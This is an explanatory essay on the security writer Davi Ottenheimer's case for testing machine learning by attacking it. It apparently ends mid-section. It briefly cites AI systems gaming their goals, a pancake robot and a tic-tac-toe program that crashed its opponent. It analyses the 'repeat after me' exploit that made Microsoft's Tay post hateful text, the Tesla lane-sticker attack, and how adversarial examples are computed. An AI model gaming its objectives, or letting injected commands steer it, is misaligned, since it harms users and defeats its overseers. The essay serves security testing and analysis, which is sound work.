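# Davi Ottenheimer on adversarial attacks against machine learning systems

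## Ottenheimer's argument that machine learning should be tested by attacking it

Davi Ottenheimer is a computer security practitioner who writes the blog flyingpenguin. Since 2016 he has collected failures of machine learning systems in talks and posts, and has argued that people need to break these systems more to make them safe. He came to the subject through corporate security. A short IANS Research profile, *Davi Ottenheimer*, covers three decades of his work, including time at Yahoo and the database company MongoDB. He also studied philosophy and history, and his slides quote David Hume as well as citing software.

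Ottenheimer is vice president of trust and digital ethics at Inrupt, which Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, co-founded. Inrupt develops Solid, a technology that lets people keep their data in personal stores called pods and decide who may use it. In a *CHANGEMAKERS* interview about that work, Ottenheimer said that big data needs an off button and a reset button, and he mentions both again in his advice on testing AI.

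### Training, testing and attack

Machine learning builds a program from examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit the examples. During testing, developers run the model on examples they held back from training and count how often it gets them right.

In supervised learning, each training example is labelled with the right answer, such as whether an email is spam. The model can then sort new cases into categories (classification) or predict a number (regression). Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabelled data, for instance by grouping similar records (clustering). In reinforcement learning, a program can learn a task such as playing a game by acting, collecting rewards and adjusting its behaviour to earn more. The rewards may arrive long after the actions that earned them.

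An attacker can target a finished machine learning model through the inputs it receives in use. Security researchers call this evasion. For example, a spammer might respell a word until the filter lets the email through. The respelled email is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered, often in a way people barely notice, so that the model gets it wrong. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data from which the model learns, so the model is already compromised when it goes into use. To decide which attacks deserve attention, a defender writes a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

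Security people also sort harms by the property they damage. Confidentiality means only people with permission can see the data. Integrity means the data and processing are correct and nobody has improperly changed them. Availability means the system works when people need it.

A good test score offers little protection against evasion. McDaniel, Papernot and Celik explained why in *Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2016), a few months before Ottenheimer's best-known talk. Accuracy measures average performance on the inputs developers expect, but security depends on the worst case because the attacker picks the input. The researchers imagine every possible email as a point on a plane, with a curved line separating spam from real mail. The model is trained on only a small sample of these points, from which it derives a straight line. That line can classify every training example correctly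 and still differ from the true curve in places. Adversarial examples lie in the gaps between the two lines. A spammer can find one by trial and error, and an attacker with information about the model can calculate one. McDaniel and colleagues therefore wanted to measure how much someone has to change an input before the model misclassifies it, in addition to measuring accuracy.

### The Kiwicon talk

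Ottenheimer made a similar demand with less mathematics. On 18 November 2016 he spoke at Kiwicon, a hacker conference in Wellington, New Zealand. In the abstract, he promised examples of "how and why we can and will break things" (Ottenheimer 2016, in *Kiwicon X*). The word "pwning" in the talk's title is hacker slang for defeating an opponent or taking over a machine.

Ottenheimer's slides for *Pwning Machine Learning (ML) for Fun and Profit* begin with examples of harm that did not involve an attacker. Under the heading "Bad things are happening", he showed Amazon's same-day delivery areas next to the company's defence that it does not examine data on ethnic composition. He also cited the news organisation ProPublica, which had compared scores predicting whether defendants would reoffend with what the defendants later did. The scores were wrong 40% of the time, and they falsely marked black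 defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The next examples were a British road-recognition system that did badly in Botswana and a fatal Tesla crash.

Turning to causes, Ottenheimer presented a 1958 prediction that a Navy computer would walk, talk and be conscious alongside the claim by HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, that its kind never makes mistakes. He argued instead that algorithms now repeat whatever mistakes they learn, and do so faster. He then showed a slide on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which he treated as a case of people bypassing learning altogether, and went through ways to break each class of machine learning.

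For supervised learning, Ottenheimer used the example of a spam filter. "Viagra pills sale" is easy to label as spam, so the spammer writes "ViAGR4! P1l1s fur sail" instead. He also showed a face detector that reported no face. For unsupervised learning, he showed a picture of a bus that a classifier labels an "ostrich" after a small alteration, a no-parking sign that becomes a "stop" sign, and a lip-reading program that is confused by an English accent. The part on reinforcement learning is thin, with only a definition and three slides titled "Reinforcement Learning Defeat", whose text describes no method of attack. The only link on those slides leads to a video that Ottenheimer had used three months earlier, in *Great Disasters of Machine Learning* (2016), as an example of Google celebrating a false victory for its driverless cars.

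The next slide contains only Ottenheimer's thesis, "To fix ML safety, we need to break ML more." He does not explain in the slides how breaking ML would help fix it. The closest he comes to a reason is a little later, when he quotes Hume, who held that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be more miraculous still. Ottenheimer then says that a "winning result" in testing is one that nobody has yet proved wrong enough to rule out. He presents holding back test data as the machine's version of human reflection. On this view, a high score is a claim that still needs a serious attempt to refute it, and an attack is such an attempt.

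Organisers of hacking contests have since built events around that idea. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* describes one in which contestants attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. To win, contestants had to show that they could make the model respond inappropriately more often than its model card, the developer's published description of it, indicated, so a single embarrassing answer was not enough. This task is much more precise than "break it" because it specifies in advance which claim is being tested and what would refute it.

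### Machine errors and human biases

Immediately after stating his thesis, Ottenheimer showed a slide labelled a "menu of attacks". It lists conditions under which human judgment goes wrong: too much information, not enough meaning, a need to act fast, and limits to memory. Psychologists call the resulting errors cognitive biases, and they are regular enough for a con artist to rely on. Ottenheimer made the link between these biases and attacks explicit seven years later. The abstract in flyingpenguin's *Pentesting AI* (2023) describes how social engineers, attackers who trick people rather than machines, use human biases to force predictable failures, and adds that AI takes the problem to another level.

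In the Kiwicon slides, Ottenheimer uses the Tesla crash as his worked example and attributes a bias to both the car's software and the driver. In his account, the software "thought it was winning" and needed to act fast, while the driver imagined that the car was better than it was. The driver's bias is ordinary psychology and plausible, but the software's is a metaphor. Ottenheimer seems to have known the limits of such metaphors, since another slide compares waiting for a human-like machine brain to waiting for airplanes to grow feathers.

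The comparison works best as advice to look for errors that repeat, because attackers can exploit them. A list of human weaknesses would not have led anyone to the attack that made a model classify a bus as an ostrich, since people still see a bus in the altered image. McDaniel and colleagues stress that humans often cannot tell adversarial examples from the originals. Researchers found the attack by treating the search for a damaging change as a mathematical optimisation problem.

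### Problems with the sorting

The ostrich example also belongs under supervised learning. A program can answer "ostrich" only if somebody gave it that word, and it got the word from labelled training pictures. The stop sign belongs there too. McDaniel and colleagues, who use a sign-reading network as their main example, say the models they discuss learn from labelled data, in this case many signs, each with its type. A lip-reader that produces English sentences also needs sentences to learn from. So all three of the examples Ottenheimer gives of breaking unsupervised learning are examples of breaking supervised learning. They do not match his definitions, which were fine, or his own slide, which lists classification under supervised learning.

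This categorization error matters to anyone who wants to use the talk as a test plan. An attack on unsupervised learning might target a monitor that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. An intruder could send slightly odd traffic for weeks, until the monitor counts it as normal. This attack is called poisoning, and a tester who had prepared only altered pictures would never find it. Knowing the class of learning also doesn't help much in predicting whether small changes will fool a model, since McDaniel and colleagues expect their argument to hold for almost every kind of machine learning. The threat model is a better guide, because it matters far more whether the attacker can reach the inputs or the training data, and how much the attacker knows.

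The slides also group unfair outcomes, accidents and deliberate attacks together, with good reason. An accident and an evasion attack can both happen because the model is wrong about the same kind of input. If the lip-reading system makes mistakes with an accent, an attacker could exploit that weakness. The harm to someone hit by a car is the same whether its software misread a sign because of glare or because someone tampered with the sign. Security testers' habit of distrusting the vendor's numbers is useful for all three problems. Ottenheimer's *Great Disasters* slides even rank freeways, boulevards, residential streets and city centres by "adversarial environment", though the danger there comes from traffic and pedestrians rather than attackers.

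But these failures need different remedies. Recordings of more accents should help the lip-reader, because the people it fails are ordinary users whom its training data left out. More ordinary data does much less against an attacker, who looks for whatever gap remains. Nobody tampered with the inputs to the reoffending scores. ProPublica found the disparity by comparing predictions with outcomes in normal operation, and a team that only looked for ways to fool the software could have missed it completely. Towards the end of the talk, Ottenheimer moved even further from broken systems and discussed the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's warning signs for algorithms (widespread, secret and destructive). He also discussed surveillance by cameras, police sensors and sewage analysis, much of which is worrying because it works.

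Attacking a machine learning system may not lead to a fix. Testers who find a flaw in conventional software can usually tell the owner how to fix it, but those who find an adversarial example often cannot. In 2016 McDaniel and colleagues listed several ways to make models more resilient, such as requiring higher confidence before a model gives an answer, but they warned that this one reduces accuracy and that others were not well understood. Years later, in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a computer security researcher presented the field's history as a cautionary tale to an audience that works on AI alignment.

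### Later versions of the argument

Ottenheimer has never relied on attack alone. *Great Disasters*, from August 2016, proposed human remedies: question the values behind a system, use machines to assist people rather than take over their authority, and hold the owner of an algorithm accountable. His call to break more came that November, and his later talks combine it with these remedies.

In *Breaking Bad AI*, presented at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event, Ottenheimer (2020) distinguished two meanings of "break". Some breakages call for a replacement or an adjustment, and work then continues. But when a system "breaks bad", he argued, its owners should stop and build standards of trust. He proposed asking whether a product is safe, whether it is moral, whether its mistakes are reversible, and whether its owner can switch it off without loss. He also criticized using miles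 driven to measure a driverless car's safety, arguing that adding 2+2 over and over does not demonstrate skill in mathematics. McDaniel and colleagues' distinction between the average and the worst case provides a technical basis for this criticism.

The 2020 slides also add some examples missing from the Kiwicon section on reinforcement learning. A robot that was supposed to keep a pancake off the floor learned to throw it as high as possible. A tic-tac-toe program won by playing so far off the board that its opponent ran out of memory. Both exploited loopholes in their own goals without an attacker, and a tester can look for such loopholes before release.

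By 2023 Ottenheimer had stopped sorting attacks by class of learning. *Pentesting AI* takes its name from penetration testing, the practice of hiring someone to break into a system so that its owner can repair its weak points. It offers six tests, two for each of the three classic security properties.

| Property | Test | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Negative guidance | Refusals that help a questioner work out the secret |
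| Confidentiality | Membership inference | Signs that a particular person's record was in the training data |
| Availability | Resource exhaustion | Automated behaviour that ties up roads, staff or emergency lines |
| Availability | Prediction inversion | Failure on requests for something absent or broken, such as a gap in a fence |
| Integrity | Prompt injection | Text that talks a language model out of its restrictions |
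| Integrity | Input manipulation | Changes of light, colour or setting that alter what a system recognises |

This scheme is better. It does not depend on how a model learned, so the ostrich example clearly belongs under input manipulation. It also covers leaks of personal data, which the Kiwicon list left out, and the old spam trick of misspelling words. Writing Covid-19 as "C0V1D" was enough to get misinformation out of Google's chatbot Bard.

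Some entries are still odd. A wrong picture of a fence is an error of correctness, which would normally count under integrity. The entries also still mix accidents with attacks. To illustrate resource exhaustion, Ottenheimer used wearable health sensors that mistakenly placed 185 emergency calls in ten days, and a navigation app that sent 15,000 cars through a New Jersey town with 18 police officers. Both were unintentional, though someone could now try to cause similar problems deliberately.

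The larger change is to the purpose of testing. In his 2023 slides, Ottenheimer requires testers to challenge two baselines, whether people can turn a system off and whether they can reset it. He ends by proposing Solid, his employer's technology, as the means of reset. In a post on the same talk, *Pen Testers Need to Hack AI… Out of Existence*, he complained that a penetration tester assesses an AI system for safety while nobody decides whether the application is acceptable in the first place. He pointed out that a server can be secure and its owner can still run it in an unacceptable way. The reoffending scores from his Kiwicon slides are an example, since a tester could fix every security hole in the software without correcting the false labels.

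## The Tay chatbot: corrupted learning or an unprotected command?

Ottenheimer's Kiwicon slide on Tay summarized an argument he had made eight months earlier, within days of the chatbot's failure. Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. It designed the chatbot to imitate a 19-year-old American woman and entertain people aged 18 to 24. Microsoft said it had built Tay from anonymized public data and material by staff, including improvisational comedians. It also promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (Snopes, 2016).

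Within hours Tay was praising Hitler, calling for genocide and using racial slurs. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and began deleting the worst tweets. On 30 March the company accidentally switched Tay back on. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, the bot posted some drug-related tweets and then got stuck in a loop, so Microsoft took it offline again.

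In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), Ottenheimer argued that Tay's abusers had found a command that made it copy whatever they typed, and that nobody had taught it anything. He was rejecting the popular explanation that Twitter users had taught Tay to be racist. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reported that Tay absorbed users' invective as part of its learning and then began to produce it unprompted. That would be poisoning through conversation, in which the attackers' messages become training data and the bot later repeats what it has learned to people who had nothing to do with the attack.

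### The "repeat after me" command

In Ottenheimer's account, a user told Tay to repeat after them, and Tay replied that it would do its best. The user typed something offensive, and Tay posted the same words. The user then took a screenshot of only Tay's last message, so that the bot seemed to have come up with the statement itself. Ottenheimer compared this to recording your own voice on tape, playing it back and announcing that the machine is alive.

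He also compared Tay to a payment terminal that still accepts test cards. Developers use these cards to test a terminal without moving real money. If the terminal is installed in a shop with that function still on, anyone with a test card can take goods without paying, and someone will eventually leak the key. In this analogy, "repeat after me" was a developer's tool that Microsoft had not removed or locked.

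This is why Ottenheimer called the command a backdoor, meaning a function that gives control to anyone who knows it exists. He admitted that he was using the word "liberally". A backdoor usually lets someone past a check that stops everyone else, whereas Tay had no check on this command at all. His real complaint was the lack of authentication, a step that establishes whether the person giving a command is allowed to give it. (Machine learning researchers also use "backdoor" for a hidden response that a model has learned from poisoned data, which is a different problem.)

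The command may not have been a forgotten tool either. BuzzFeed News described it as a game, alongside another in which Tay circled a face in a photo and posted a message over it. If Microsoft meant the public to play, the test-card comparison fails, because test cards are not meant for customers. Two reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, differ on the command's origin. One calls it a function built into Tay, while the other says it is not publicly known whether it was a built-in feature. This uncertainty matters little to Ottenheimer's main point, since a stranger could choose Tay's words in either case.

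BuzzFeed's leading example supports him. A user tried to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark, but Tay declined to comment on such issues. The user then started the repeat game and got the remark. If Tay had already learned to make such remarks, the user would not have needed the game.

### The evidence for dictation

Ottenheimer relied on reading whole conversation threads. He wrote in the flyingpenguin post that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause was "almost always" dictation. He urged readers to demand the full thread whenever somebody cited an offensive tweet, which is good advice because a screenshot can leave out the command. But he published only what he called a small, non-random sample, and he gave no count of the offensive tweets or the exceptions. Elsewhere in the post he made the much stronger claim that any objectionable statement began with "repeat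 after me", which turned out to be false.

Russell Thomas, then a PhD candidate in computational social science at George Mason University, published a timeline on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He traced the attack on Tay through /pol/, a board on the forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people they consider mainstream. The board's first thread about Tay began at 11:00 on launch day. For almost six hours, its users baited the bot more or less at random and showed no knowledge of how it worked. At about 16:50, a Twitter user found the command by accident. Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions and a demonstration on 4chan.

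The order of events supports Ottenheimer. If abusive conversation was enough to corrupt Tay, those six hours should have had some effect, yet Thomas found that the early trolling had not poisoned it. This is not conclusive, because Tay might, for example, have processed new conversations in batches, so that the morning's abuse could not show up until the evening.

Thomas was less sure what happened to the dictated text. He first wrote that Tay added it to its language system, where it could reuse and remix the words, and he called this poisoning. He withdrew the claim the same day because he could find no sign that Tay had used the text again. But his post still contains a guess that developers created the command to feed text into the language system by hand and see what happened. If that was its purpose, dictated text did enter the system. Thomas also suggested that the command might instead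 date from before the full language system was working.

In a follow-up, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas linked the command to ALICE, a free chatbot that works from hand-written rules, each pairing something a user might type with a reply. In a set of rules derived from a 2001 version of ALICE, he found entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this". He inferred that Microsoft had used ALICE or a similar library and had not removed old rules. This was plausible because Tay appeared to have other hand-written rules, including one to deflect trolling about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign.

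His own test counts against the inference. When he typed "repeat after me" into an online version of ALICE, it replied with three dots. The rule he had found in the older set produced a complaint about word games. Only "repeat this" produced an echo. So the phrase that worked on Tay did not work on ALICE, and someone would have had to rewrite the rule to get Tay's behaviour. The match mainly shows that chatbot authors had long expected people to type "repeat after me".

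Ottenheimer wrote that Thomas had "reversed the bot", meaning worked out its design from the outside, and that there was now "scientific proof" that AI was not compromised. This overstates Thomas's evidence. Thomas may have called his find a smoking gun, but he stated in Exploring Possibility Space that he had no access to Tay's code, test results or procedures. He described his claims as extrapolations and said he might be wrong.

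### Offensive tweets that nobody dictated

Ottenheimer cited The Verge as having independently reached his conclusion after looking through more than 96,000 tweets. Its article, *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), attributes "many" of Tay's nastiest remarks to copying. But right after the passage Ottenheimer quoted, it says that some of the weirder remarks came out unprompted. Tay made remarks about two celebrities without being asked to repeat them. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When users tweeted Caitlyn Jenner's former name at the bot, it praised her in one reply and denied that she was a real woman in another.

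Ottenheimer knew about the Gervais reply but dismissed it as The Guardian stretching to find a counterexample. Thomas examined it more carefully. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* (2016) had reported that users dictated some, but not all, of the offensive comments. Thomas at first discounted the "not all" because the article appeared to use pictures that trolls had posted. He then found the Gervais thread in Google's cache and conceded that the reply was not a case of "repeat after me".

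The Gervais reply refutes the claim that users dictated every objectionable tweet, but it doesn't show that they had taught Tay anything. Thomas thought it was a typical computer-generated sentence that linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and put them in the wrong context. He suggested that asking whether Gervais was a Christian might have produced a sentence with the same structure about Jesus.

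Another possibility is that Tay was toxic before anyone spoke to it. *TayAndYou*, an essay on Smerity.com that Thomas recommended, shows a witty reply from Tay that duplicates a tweet from a month earlier. It argues that most of the clever or offensive replies that attracted attention were near-exact repeats of old posts, and that Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, similarly described it as a search engine. Outsiders could not check the training data because Microsoft identified it only as "public data", as New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* pointed out.

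If Tay's training data was bad from the start, the popular story that users corrupted the chatbot is wrong, but so is Ottenheimer's claim that AI was not involved. A model that reproduces bigotry from its training data is a failure of machine learning, even if no user corrupted it. The journalist Stilgherrian reported a looser summary from Ottenheimer, "weak intelligence weakened by weakness", which fits the mixed evidence better.

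Microsoft's statements leave the question open. The first, which Snopes quoted, said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns". The company then told a reporter for eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like a command. On 25 March Peter Lee, corporate vice president of Microsoft Research, apologised in a post called "Learning from Tay's introduction". He wrote that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability and that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", but he did not identify the vulnerability. Either an open command or a system that learns from strangers without checking what they write would fit this description.

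Thomas read the apology as an admission that Microsoft had done too little testing against trolls, but he thought the more likely failure was in ordinary quality assurance, where somebody should have noticed the command and removed it before release. His view qualifies Ottenheimer's later advice to break machine learning more, because if the command was a written rule, reading through the rules would have found it more reliably than attacking the bot.

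On the public evidence, users dictated many of Tay's worst tweets, but Tay also generated some offensive replies without dictation. The evidence that users' abuse changed the underlying model is weak.

### Records that would settle the question

Microsoft's code would show whether a rule handled "repeat after me" and whether Tay saved the dictated text for later use. Its conversation logs, including private messages, would show how many offensive tweets directly followed the command. For the remaining tweets, an investigator could search for the wording in the original training data and in users' earlier messages. If Microsoft had saved copies of the model at launch and at shutdown, the investigator could ask both the same questions. If only the later copy tended to give an offensive answer, that would suggest Tay had learned it from users.

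Thomas quoted a developer who had used logs to settle a similar question. The developer's chatbot had become casually racist a day or two after activation, and the developer traced the change to one particularly vitriolic user. Months later the chatbot was much less racist but still produced an occasional slur. Thomas used the case to illustrate that persistent trolling can poison a chatbot, though he did not believe it was the main cause of Tay's worst tweets.

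| Explanation | What the records would show | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation | The command just before the offensive tweet, with no later reuse of the text | Remove the command, or restrict it to authenticated developers |
| Poisoning through conversation | Users' phrases appearing later in replies to other people | Restore a clean copy, then filter and limit what the bot learns from users |
| Bad data before launch | Similar answers from the launch copy, with matching text in the original data | Filter the original data and retrain |

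All three explanations could be true of different tweets, and each calls for a different repair. Filtering the training data would not disable the command, because Tay would still copy whatever a user had just typed. Removing the command would leave any abuse that the model had already learned. Resetting Tay to its launch version, the kind of remedy Ottenheimer later told testers to look for, would not fix data that was bad from the start. A filter on Tay's output might catch some tweets of all three kinds, but Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that the bot already had some filters for vulgarity.

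Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, considered other fixes in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky*. Microsoft could stop Tay from learning from a single user, keep newly learned material out of its public tweets, or have a person moderate them. Hammond thought these all missed the root problem, that Tay didn't understand what it was saying, and he wanted it to recognise when someone was manipulating it. Like Ottenheimer, he objected to the word "learning", but he did so because he thought recording, slicing and reassembling text hardly deserves the name. He still believed that Microsoft had designed Tay to reuse what people typed.

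### How others classified the attack

The poisoning explanation has lasted. The July 2026 version of *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the research organisation MITRE, still lists the case as "Tay Poisoning". In MITRE's account, the attackers use "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset towards offensive language, which is essentially the mechanism that Thomas proposed and then withdrew for lack of evidence. MITRE names Microsoft as the reporter, but Microsoft's apology does not describe that mechanism. Someone who relied on the entry to plan a defence might filter the training data carefully and leave a similar command unprotected.

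O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, a chapter from a book on language model security, calls Tay one of the first examples of a vulnerability specific to language models. But if Thomas was right that the command was a hand-written rule, the weakness did not depend on a language model. ALICE, which runs on such rules, also echoed whatever followed "repeat this".

Ottenheimer does not appear to have discussed Tay at any length after Kiwicon, or to have compared it with prompt injection, one of his 2023 tests.

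## Physical tricks that fool vision and lane-detection systems

Ottenheimer has criticised the cameras in driverless cars since 2016, and several of his examples involve road signs. His Kiwicon slide showed a no-parking sign that becomes a "stop" sign, and Ottenheimer (2017), in *Hidden Hot Battle Lessons of Cold War*, later showed more traffic-sign errors under the label "Spotted in Wild". His 2020 RSA slides showed Teslas confusing stop, no-parking and speed-limit signs, and misreading speed limits as 85 and 105 mph. Ottenheimer (2021), in *Why Did The Driverless Car Cross The Road?*, cited a paper under the heading "Trivial Inexpensive Attacks Defeat Best Cameras". The paper appears to be the work by three Purdue University researchers that The Next Web described in *Researchers fooled AI into ignoring stop signs using a cheap projector* (2021).

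None of these slides covers an attack on lane detection, the part of a driving system that finds lane lines in camera images. The best-known such attack, on a Tesla in 2019, is therefore not one of Ottenheimer's examples, but it does test his general claim that people trust these systems too much.

### What a 90% score can hide

SegNet, a segmentation model from the University of Cambridge, assigns every pixel of a street image to a category such as road, building or cyclist. In his August 2016 slides, Ottenheimer quoted a statement that SegNet labels more than 90% of pixels correctly. He then showed its output on a road outside the United Kingdom and asked whether "this disaster" was really what its makers called more than 90% correct.

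The figure is less reassuring than it seems, because a model can label 90% of pixels correctly and still miss a cyclist completely. An image of 360 by 480 pixels has 172,800 pixels, so a model with 90% accuracy gets 17,280 wrong. A cyclist 40 pixels wide and 100 high takes up at most 4,000 pixels, or 2.3% of the image, so a model that missed only the cyclist would still score over 97%. Road, sky and buildings fill most street scenes, so the overall score mainly measures how well the model recognises those.

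Ottenheimer later suggested that banks might settle for 90% in fraud detection, but that systems for recognising humans should reach 99%. Raising the pixel score to 99% would not be enough, because the same image would still have 1,728 wrong pixels, the area of a pedestrian 24 pixels wide and 72 high. A more useful test would count how many of the pedestrians and cyclists the model found, and report its worst results as well as its average.

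The 90% figure describes the images that SegNet's makers tested, so the foreign road does not refute it. The example does undermine the assumption that the figure holds on other roads, although one bad picture isn't enough to estimate how often the model fails there. This illustrates Ottenheimer's point at Kiwicon that a winning result is only "not yet" shown to be wrong. Held-back test images often come from the same streets and cameras as the training images, so testing on them reveals little about how the model performs on a road that looks different.

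The labels used to test a vision model can also be wrong. Ottenheimer cited a dataset for driverless cars with hundreds of unlabelled pedestrians and dozens of unlabelled cyclists. If a test set has such gaps, a model isn't penalised for missing an unlabelled pedestrian and may be penalised for detecting one.

### The 2016 Tesla crash

Ottenheimer returns most often to the death of Joshua Brown on 7 May 2016, when Brown's Tesla Model S hit a tractor-trailer crossing a Florida highway. The car was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can keep a car in its lane and control its speed. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor Brown noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky, and that a sensor did detect the truck but classified it as an overhead sign.

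Ottenheimer had a different theory, which Wagenseil (2016), in *Self-Driving Cars Could “Create Hell on Earth”*, reported from a security conference in Las Vegas. The truck driver remembered the car changing lanes at the last moment and heading for the middle of the trailer. Ottenheimer suggested that the car "may have thought there was an open lane" between the front and rear wheels. His theory is possible, but it rests on one witness's memory, and Ottenheimer offered no data from the car to support it.

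He also argued that there had been plenty of time to react. The truck driver had seen the car at the top of a hill. Ottenheimer put the hill 1,000 feet away and calculated that the car took 11 seconds to cover that distance at the speed limit of 65 mph, or 95 feet per second. But his own slide lists the car's speed as 74 mph, or about 109 feet per second, which leaves only about 9 seconds. His conclusion still holds, because a Tesla stopped from 60 mph in 108 feet in a test he cited, which implies roughly 165 feet from 74 mph.

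Ottenheimer called Brown's crash a failure of data integrity. This only partly fits the usual definition, because the car's picture of the road was wrong but no attacker had tampered with it. He also concluded from the investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that manufacturers are responsible because drivers will not pay constant attention. NHTSA's formal decision was more cautious. It closed the case without identifying a safety-related defect trend, and added that this was not a finding that no defect existed. It also noted that Tesla had updated Autopilot so that drivers who ignored its alerts could lose the function for the rest of the drive.

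Ottenheimer's case is stronger when he shows the same error recurring. He listed a second fatal collision with a trailer in March 2019, after Tesla had changed both hardware and software. He listed another from March 2021, at 3 a.m., when a bright sky could not have been the cause, though his slide gives no evidence that Autopilot was on. He also cited NHTSA's count of 11 Teslas that had hit vehicles at emergency scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones. In a later post, *Tesla FSD Blind and Dumb*, he objected to calling a collision with a deer an edge case, since deer are more common than stop signs in many parts of America.

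### How to search for a harmful change

Accidents reveal a model's errors one at a time. An attacker can look for them systematically by treating evasion as an optimisation problem. Let x be an image, f the model and t the output that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ for which

f(x + δ) = t

and every pixel remains a valid colour. "Smallest" might mean the least change to any single pixel, or the least total change. Researchers made the "ostrich" bus this way.

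An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would raise the score for "ostrich". The attacker then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, recalculates, and repeats until the label changes. Without a copy, the attacker has to use trial and error, which is slower.

A simplified model shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose the score for "ostrich" is a weighted sum of the 172,800 pixels in a grey image, where brightness runs from 0 to 1 and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker brightens the pixels with positive weights by 0.01 and darkens the rest by 0.01, the score rises by 172,800 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 17. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by about 0.04. A developer who tested this model with random noise would therefore think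 it very stable, even though a calculated change of the same size could easily overturn its answer. Real neural networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly like this over small changes.

Fooling a vision system is harder on a real road because the attacker can't adjust every pixel that reaches the camera, only the surface of a sign or a stretch of tarmac. The alteration also has to keep working as the car approaches and the angle and light change. But it doesn't have to be invisible, since a driver may see a sticker and think nothing of it.

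### Stickers that created a lane

Tencent Keen Security Lab, a team at the Chinese technology conglomerate Tencent, spent several years attacking Teslas. Its *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) covers the Model S. According to the team's summary, reproduced in Security Boulevard's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla’s Autopilot* (2019), the researchers had root privileges (full administrative control) on the Autopilot computer and used them to take remote control of the steering. They also created adversarial examples for the automatic wipers and for lane detection.

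Members of the team and academic colleagues later explained the lane attack in more detail in *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021). They automated the search for a working sticker layout in two stages, because they judged that putting stickers on the ground and moving them until the car went the wrong way would be slow and error-prone.

They began by reverse-engineering Autopilot's firmware to find out what image the lane detector received. They then added markings to camera images on a computer and searched for ones that the detector would accept as a lane but a driver would hardly notice. Finally, they worked out the size and position of the matching markings on a real road. This conversion was necessary because ten pixels near the horizon cover much more road than ten pixels just in front of the car.

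The team tried to make a real lane disappear and to make a false one appear. In the first attack, they blurred the left lane markings, but the car still recognised the lane, according to IFLScience's *Hackers Make Tesla Autopilot Swerve Into Oncoming Traffic Using Just Stickers*. They concluded that an attacker would struggle to use unobtrusive markings to disable lane recognition in a moving Tesla.

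The team made the false lane with only three small stickers. On a test track, Autopilot followed them into the oncoming lane. The stickers in the team's video were white, but The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground* reported a similar result with small red ones, which people would be less likely to notice.

Both results probably have the same cause. Real lane lines are often worn, broken or covered, and a car that needed perfect lines would lose its lane constantly. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* suggested that Tesla had therefore trained its system on many imperfect lines. Such training teaches a detector to report a lane on weak evidence, which helps it find faded lines but can also lead it to mistake three stickers in a row for one. The detector would do better on a conventional test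 on worn roads because of this tolerance, and the test would not reveal the danger.

The researchers argued that a car should recognise when a lane leads into oncoming traffic and ignore it, according to CDRinfo's *Hackers Use Little Stickers To Trick Tesla Autopilot Into The Wrong Lane*. This would not require a better line detector, but the car would need another reliable way to tell which side of the road it should be on, such as a map or the movement of other vehicles. Ottenheimer similarly thought "basic context inputs" would prevent a car from confusing signs.

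The experiment tested only one car, so the result may not apply to others. *WIP: On Robustness of Lane Detection Models*, a paper from a workshop on automotive security, pointed out that researchers had shown the sticker attack only on the Model S, whose detector uses segmentation, as SegNet does. It also noted that another attack, using a malicious road patch, had been tried only on OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that finds lanes by fitting curves.

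Tesla replied that the attack was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes, and should always be ready to do so. This is a fair answer for an attentive driver, but Brown did not brake in 2016 when he had about nine seconds to see a truck, and a car that follows a false lane may leave far less time. A month earlier, Brown had posted a video in which a truck almost forced his car off the road. He admitted he had not been watching in that direction, and Ottenheimer told the Las Vegas audience that Brown had waited 20 seconds for the car to take over. If drivers relax because the system usually works, its maker can't count on them to catch its rare mistakes.

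### Tape on a speed sign

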